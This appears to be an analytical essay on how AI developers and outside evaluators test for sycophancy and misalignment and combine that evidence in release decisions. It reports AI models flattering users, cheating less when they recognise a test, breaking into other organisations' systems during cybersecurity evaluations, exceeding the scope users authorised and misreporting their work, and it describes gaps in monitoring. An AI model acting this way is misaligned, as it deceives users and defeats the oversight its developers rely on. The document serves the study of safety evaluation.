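OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for a time. In July 2025, Georgetown Law could find only high-level summaries of the company's fixes and no independent verification. But in early August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported scores from a new offline evaluation, in which a lower score means less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

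These figures share a weakness with the ratings that caused the trouble. OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a better score might partly reflect a model that has learned what the grader objects to. The measurement on real conversations is more convincing because nobody chose the prompts, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too. Georgetown Law had passed on experts' warnings that models might develop more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect.

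OpenAI then widened its testing to related harms. In October 2025 it described work with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. It added both to its pre-launch safety review with GPT-5.1 that November, and later reported that GPT-5.2 did better on them than GPT-5.1.

By September 2026 OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated users adapted to what the model said and graders checked every answer instead of only the last. This could catch a model that grows more indulgent as a conversation goes on. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI had also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. But the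 card has no separate section on sycophancy, as it does for safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, so readers can't see how the 2025 score has changed.

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches based on qualitative signals. According to Reuters, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it did so after the model fell short in alignment tests. There seems to be no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because of testers' impressions alone, though a company has little reason to announce one.

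A later launch shows how much discretion the promise leaves OpenAI. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman's announcement of the GPT-6.2 models that November, in which he conceded that there was more work to do on making them "nice to work with". OpenAI had known of a fault in the models' manner and released them anyway. Personality was on the list of reasons to block a launch, but the release did not necessarily break the promise, since an unpleasant model may be perfectly safe.

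The incentive to attract users also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal he circulated was to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

Outside researchers test for sycophancy in other ways. In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the writer in each case. Eleven models from several companies sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers kept contradicting chatbots until the chatbots repeated obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati, where some of those researchers work, says AI companies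 have made substantial changes since then.

Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy.

Some of the users in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* say ChatGPT's flattery is as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. The users may be remembering an older model, or they may be seeing a kind of flattery that the tests didn't cover. For example, a model can refuse to accept that the Earth is flat and still take a user's side in every quarrel.

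## How AI developers and evaluators combine alignment evidence

OpenAI promised in 2025 that testers' impressions could stop a launch, but it didn't explain how it would weigh them against other evidence about a model. By 2026, developers were publishing long assessments in which they tried to weigh many kinds of evidence together, and outsiders were reviewing some of them. Anthropic's assessments are worth following closely because the company admits to many gaps and critics have publicly disputed its reasoning.

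### Would it try, and would it succeed?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out in April and concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company's own staff used heavily and a small group of outside customers could try. The danger it covers is that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, might tamper with an organisation that relies on it, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic described six ways this could happen and asked how likely the model was to try, and how likely it was to succeed if it did. The evidence on whether it would try was the more varied:

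| Evidence | What Anthropic found | Weakness that Anthropic acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Its best-aligned released model so far, though it sometimes took worrying actions to get round obstacles | The results count only if the model is too poor at deception to fake them |
| Training history | Checks caught many faulty training tasks, including some that might have rewarded cheating | Nobody had measured how well the checks work, and they had missed some tasks |
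| Earlier models | Heavy use had revealed no hidden, consistent goals | Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Small changes to the usual training did not readily produce subtle misalignment | The experiments used a much less capable model |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity | Some reassurance about recent models | Anthropic had done only a limited amount of it |

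Anthropic assessed whether the model would succeed by relying on its own monitoring and security, and on tests of how well the model could act covertly. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

Anthropic's staff reached this verdict by judgment, without a formula. They assessed each group of evidence, applied those assessments to the six scenarios and described the result in words. They set a numerical threshold for harm, giving priority to cases that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but did not estimate the overall risk as a number.

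Much of the evidence for alignment is an absence of warning signs, and its value depends on how well a misaligned model could hide. If such a model had a 95 per cent chance of revealing its misalignment during months of heavy use, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and be very reassuring. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the ratio would be 0.9 and the record would provide almost no evidence of alignment. Anthropic thinks that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, were too poor at acting covertly to have stayed hidden. That seems plausible, but the argument weakens as models become more capable.

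### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic set out the argument more formally in a 186-page report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

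| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

All of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if that one were false, which makes it risky to judge each factor separately. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the models are bad at acting covertly, and that if they are, the chance of a widespread hidden fault is 1 per cent and safeguards would fail to contain it 10 per cent of the time. If the models are good at it, those figures are 20 and 80 per cent. The overall chance of an uncontained fault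 is then 0.9 per cent, but an assessor who averaged each factor first and then multiplied the averages would get less than 0.3 per cent. When likelihoods are given in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", an assessor can easily make this mistake, and it is hard to notice.

Anthropic says the argument supported a rating of "very low", but it rated the risk as "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. This resembles IARC's rule that a panel may depart from its table if it explains why, and a departure towards caution is the safer kind. But IARC's table is public. Mowshowitz, who leaned towards "medium", points out that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", so the choice is partly a matter of feel.

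Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the words consistently. In its system card for Mythos 5, one of the models covered in the August report, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low". If the rating was already "low", it is unclear what that report raised.

### Sixteen colleagues

Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions to assess another danger, that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond control. Its models had *saturated* most of the relevant tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to measure how capable they were. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out this level of ability now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

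Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based mainly on an internal survey. Sixteen staff members judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed it met this threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each put the chance at 40 per cent or 1 per cent, so the answers could hardly show that the risk was very low. Staff also read in the title and introduction that the survey would help to rule the dangerous level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect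 to see".

Five of the sixteen at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that "none" was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question.

It was reasonable to ask those five what they had meant, since someone who pictures an easier threshold is more likely to say the model meets it. But a colleague who pictured a harder threshold would have answered "unlikely", and nobody would have asked what they meant. Checking only the worrying answers can remove false alarms but can't reveal a missed danger. The survey was informal evidence in favour of a model, the kind a company has most reason to distrust, yet its reassuring answers got less scrutiny than its worrying ones.

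METR also didn't expect Anthropic's staff to be well calibrated about AI's effect on their work, because developers in its own trial thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the survey had little to do with it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

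The review process was a compromise. Anthropic shared unpublished material and could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and METR (2026) recommends the original version. METR also tried an approach that depends less on a company's own argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR staff assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation.

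### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

A new test can replace a saturated one for a while. For the August report, Anthropic tested whether models could find the cause of past problems from its own work, leaving out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Leaving out those problems lowers Mythos Preview's score relative to the others', so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. A bigger worry is that the 85 per cent threshold, which Anthropic thinks would represent a model that could replace its research staff, is a judgement.

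Another problem with alignment tests is that a model may realise it is being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and disagreed with it mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect any misalignment.

Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means. When they told this model that a task was a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the test called for not cheating. Before the training, the same label had made no significant difference. If a model cheats in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, never cheats when it recognises a test, and recognises four tests in five, it will cheat in only 1 per cent of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate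 more precise but would not bring it closer to the 5 per cent rate in ordinary tasks.

Evaluators can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may reveal that it suspects a test. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to write reasoning that graders like. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accidentally trained models against their written reasoning at least twice and is unsure how much this affected Mythos Preview.

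Interpretability tools could in principle detect a model's suspicion even if the model never wrote it down, but they may not be good enough yet. In a definition that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. Anthropic adds that the powerful interpretability tools that could provide this understanding "may not currently exist".

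Records of real events are harder for a model to stage, but someone has to find them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Evidence of that break-in therefore already existed when Anthropic published its reassuring report in February. The outside review helped even before METR had read anything, because it required Anthropic to collect the files.

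Everyday monitoring has similar gaps. AI models scan much of what Claude does inside Anthropic, and people then read about 50 of the most worrying transcripts a week. A second filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. The monitors look for listed problems such as deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid being observed. Mowshowitz suggests adding a category for anything the monitor doesn't understand. Like the tester's report, this category would allow unlisted faults to be reported, but it would also give people more transcripts to read.

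### A release that alignment tests stopped

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and how it reported what it had done.

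This is a success for scored tests, and it shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of them. The decision was probably easier than in the GPT-4o case because, by September 2026, tests for the relevant faults already existed and OpenAI could compare the results with the predecessor's. In April 2025, testers were uneasy, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The 2026 case is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if its testers were uneasy and its scores were good. Like an A/B test, comparison with a predecessor also misses any fault that both models share.

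### A low bar for inclusion

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard for the reports that developers write about models they use internally. They ask developers to discuss whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Behavioural tests and interpretability bear mostly on motive, while ability tests bear on means, and monitoring and access controls bear on opportunity.

Under motive, they include any worrying behaviour that staff observe, such as an unauthorised action or an anomaly that deserves investigation, even if it did no serious harm. They want a "deliberately low" threshold for inclusion, so that reports cover possible warning signs as well as confirmed cases. The tester's complaint would probably qualify. Developers would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions, much as others search for defeaters in a safety case. If they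 left out a kind of evidence on the list, they would have to explain why it was uninformative, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

The proposal deals well with evidence that a framework shuts out, but does less about evidence that is reported and then outweighed, because a company can list the tester's complaint on page 90 and release the model anyway. A low bar for reporting may even make her complaint easier to miss. If a report contains 400 anomalies and three of them matter, a busy regulator may read none of them carefully. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by tying reports to events. A significant and unforeseen incident should prompt a new safety case, and a developer whose safety case no longer holds should submit an update within 14 days.

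### Evidence at the level of the claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, start from a different complaint, that people draw conclusions about a product from evidence about a model. They distinguish four levels of evidence:

- *model level*: properties that training gives the model;
- *response level*: its answers to fixed prompts;
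- *interaction level*: how it behaves over a conversation, for instance whether it asks about an unclear request;
- *deployment level*: how the whole system works with real users, rules and supervision.

One example is a single model used in two medical products. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The products behave differently even though they use the same model, so no test of the model alone can show which product is safer.

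To find out what existing tests measure, two trained coders scored eleven well-known benchmarks on eight features of interaction. None gave credit for helping users check an answer, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reached it. In a separate experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check answers. One model's score rose to the maximum, while another's didn't change. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

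Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to publish a profile of results at each level instead of a single score. This would help with the tester's report, which doesn't contradict her company's test scores. The scores support a claim about the model's answers to fixed prompts, while her complaint, based on two days of conversation, casts doubt on a separate claim about how it behaves in conversations. The committee would still have to decide on the release, but it could no longer use the model's passing scores as a reason to dismiss her.

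A test at one level can change how probable a claim at another level is, even though it can't establish the claim. For example, if a model lies in answer to simple prompts, any product built on it is less likely to be aligned.

### Waiting for better evidence

Governments have to decide how firm the evidence must be before they regulate, which is the release committee's problem on a larger scale. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers can more easily study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. The paper also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends that the first rules produce evidence, through measures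 such as incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for firmer standards, with policy based on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of what reduces them, including how much risk AI adds to what people can do with existing tools. This is reasonable because a rule based on a guess may target the wrong danger and can be hard to repeal. If vivid scenarios are enough to justify a ban, people with an interest in the outcome will supply them. Schauer's defence of exclusionary rules applies here too, because officials may be bad at telling a sound warning from an unsound one.

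The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also asked for more transparency and for early warning of dangerous abilities. They disagree mostly about what should happen while people wait for proof. Waiting is harmless if nothing dangerous goes ahead in the meantime, as when a shuttle stays on the ground. It is much less harmless if companies keep releasing more capable models, because then only those who object have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did.

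Different rules can reasonably require different amounts of evidence. A duty to report incidents does little harm if the fear behind it proves unfounded, while a ban on a useful product may do a great deal. Casper and his co-authors therefore make a strong case for rules that gather evidence and a weaker one for rules that restrict what companies may build. California, New York and the European Union have moved toward rules that gather evidence. Delaney and colleagues read the rules in all three places as requiring developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, though they consider the European position less clear-cut.

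### One procedure, applied to an imaginary model

The company with the uneasy tester could combine its evidence by a procedure like this one:

1. Write down the claim the release depends on, and what would count as a serious fault.
2. Give each finding a lenient and a cautious likelihood ratio, and note which findings share a source.
3. Calculate the probability of a serious fault both ways. If both answers fall on the same side of the release limit, decide.
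4. If they don't, find out which disagreements matter and collect evidence on those.
5. Keep open any complaint that no listed fault explains until someone has tested it separately.

Suppose the claim is that in ordinary use the model truthfully reports what it has done for a customer. The team calls a model bad if it misreports at least 2 tasks in 100, and good if it misreports at most 1 in 1,000. As before, 10 per cent of such models are bad, and the payoffs make release worthwhile only if the probability of a bad model is below one in six. The findings conflict:

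| Finding | Level | Lenient ratio | Cautious ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed its scored tests, but its internal activity suggests it recognised half of them | Response | 0.84 | 1 |
| Some training tasks rewarded claims of success | Model | 1 | 2 |
| 14 of 16 staff are satisfied with the model | Interaction | 0.8 | 1 |
| Two users in a pilot say it claimed to have made checks that it had not made | Deployment | 1.5 | 3 |
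| The tester finds its answers evasive | Interaction | 1 | 14 |
| **Probability that the model is bad** | | **10%** | **90%** |

Somebody has already used judgement to choose the 2 per cent line and guess most of the ratios. The tester's ratio varies most because she had read the two users' complaints before she started. On the lenient reading, she is only repeating them and her report adds no evidence, while on the cautious reading she noticed the problem independently and her record allows a ratio as high as 14.

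Even a range as wide as 10 to 90 per cent shows the team which arguments to drop. The team can stop arguing about the scored tests and the staff survey, because leaving out both raises the lenient figure only to 14 per cent, still below the limit, and the cautious figure already excludes them. Leaving out any one of the other three findings could push the lenient figure over the limit.

The team therefore looks for evidence that bears directly on the claim. The pilot logged every action the model took in 5,000 tasks. These were real jobs, so the model had less reason to think it was being tested. Reviewers compare the model's account with the log for 300 random tasks. To check the reviewers, the team mixes 20 false accounts in with the 300 genuine ones. The reviewers catch 19 of the 20 and find no misreports among the model's own accounts.

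A clean result would be very unlikely if the model were bad, so even the cautious probability that it is bad falls from 90 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the reviewers had caught only half of the planted accounts, that probability would still be about 35 per cent, and the model would have to wait. The two users may well be right about what happened to them, since even a good model could misreport up to five of the 5,000 tasks.

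That settles the listed fault, false accounts of work, but leaves the tester's complaint about evasive answers. The team runs the blind comparison from earlier, and two of the three colleagues pick this model as the most evasive of the four. If all three were guessing, there would be a 16 per cent chance of at least two picking it. The team had agreed to hold the model back only if all three picked it.

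The company may now release the model under its own rule. Some committee members are uncomfortable because the rule was a guess and the result was close to the limit. Tightening a rule after seeing the result is less suspect than loosening it, so the committee compromises. It releases the model to 2 per cent of customers for a month, asks the tester to read a sample of the conversations each week, and writes down in advance what would end the trial.

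They did not get this idea from the table. They reason that if fully releasing a bad model means a loss of 5, a trial with a fiftieth of the customers should mean a loss of about 0.1. That holds for faults that harm customers one at a time, such as evasive answers, but not for a model that might break into other organisations' computers, because it could do that during a single customer's session.
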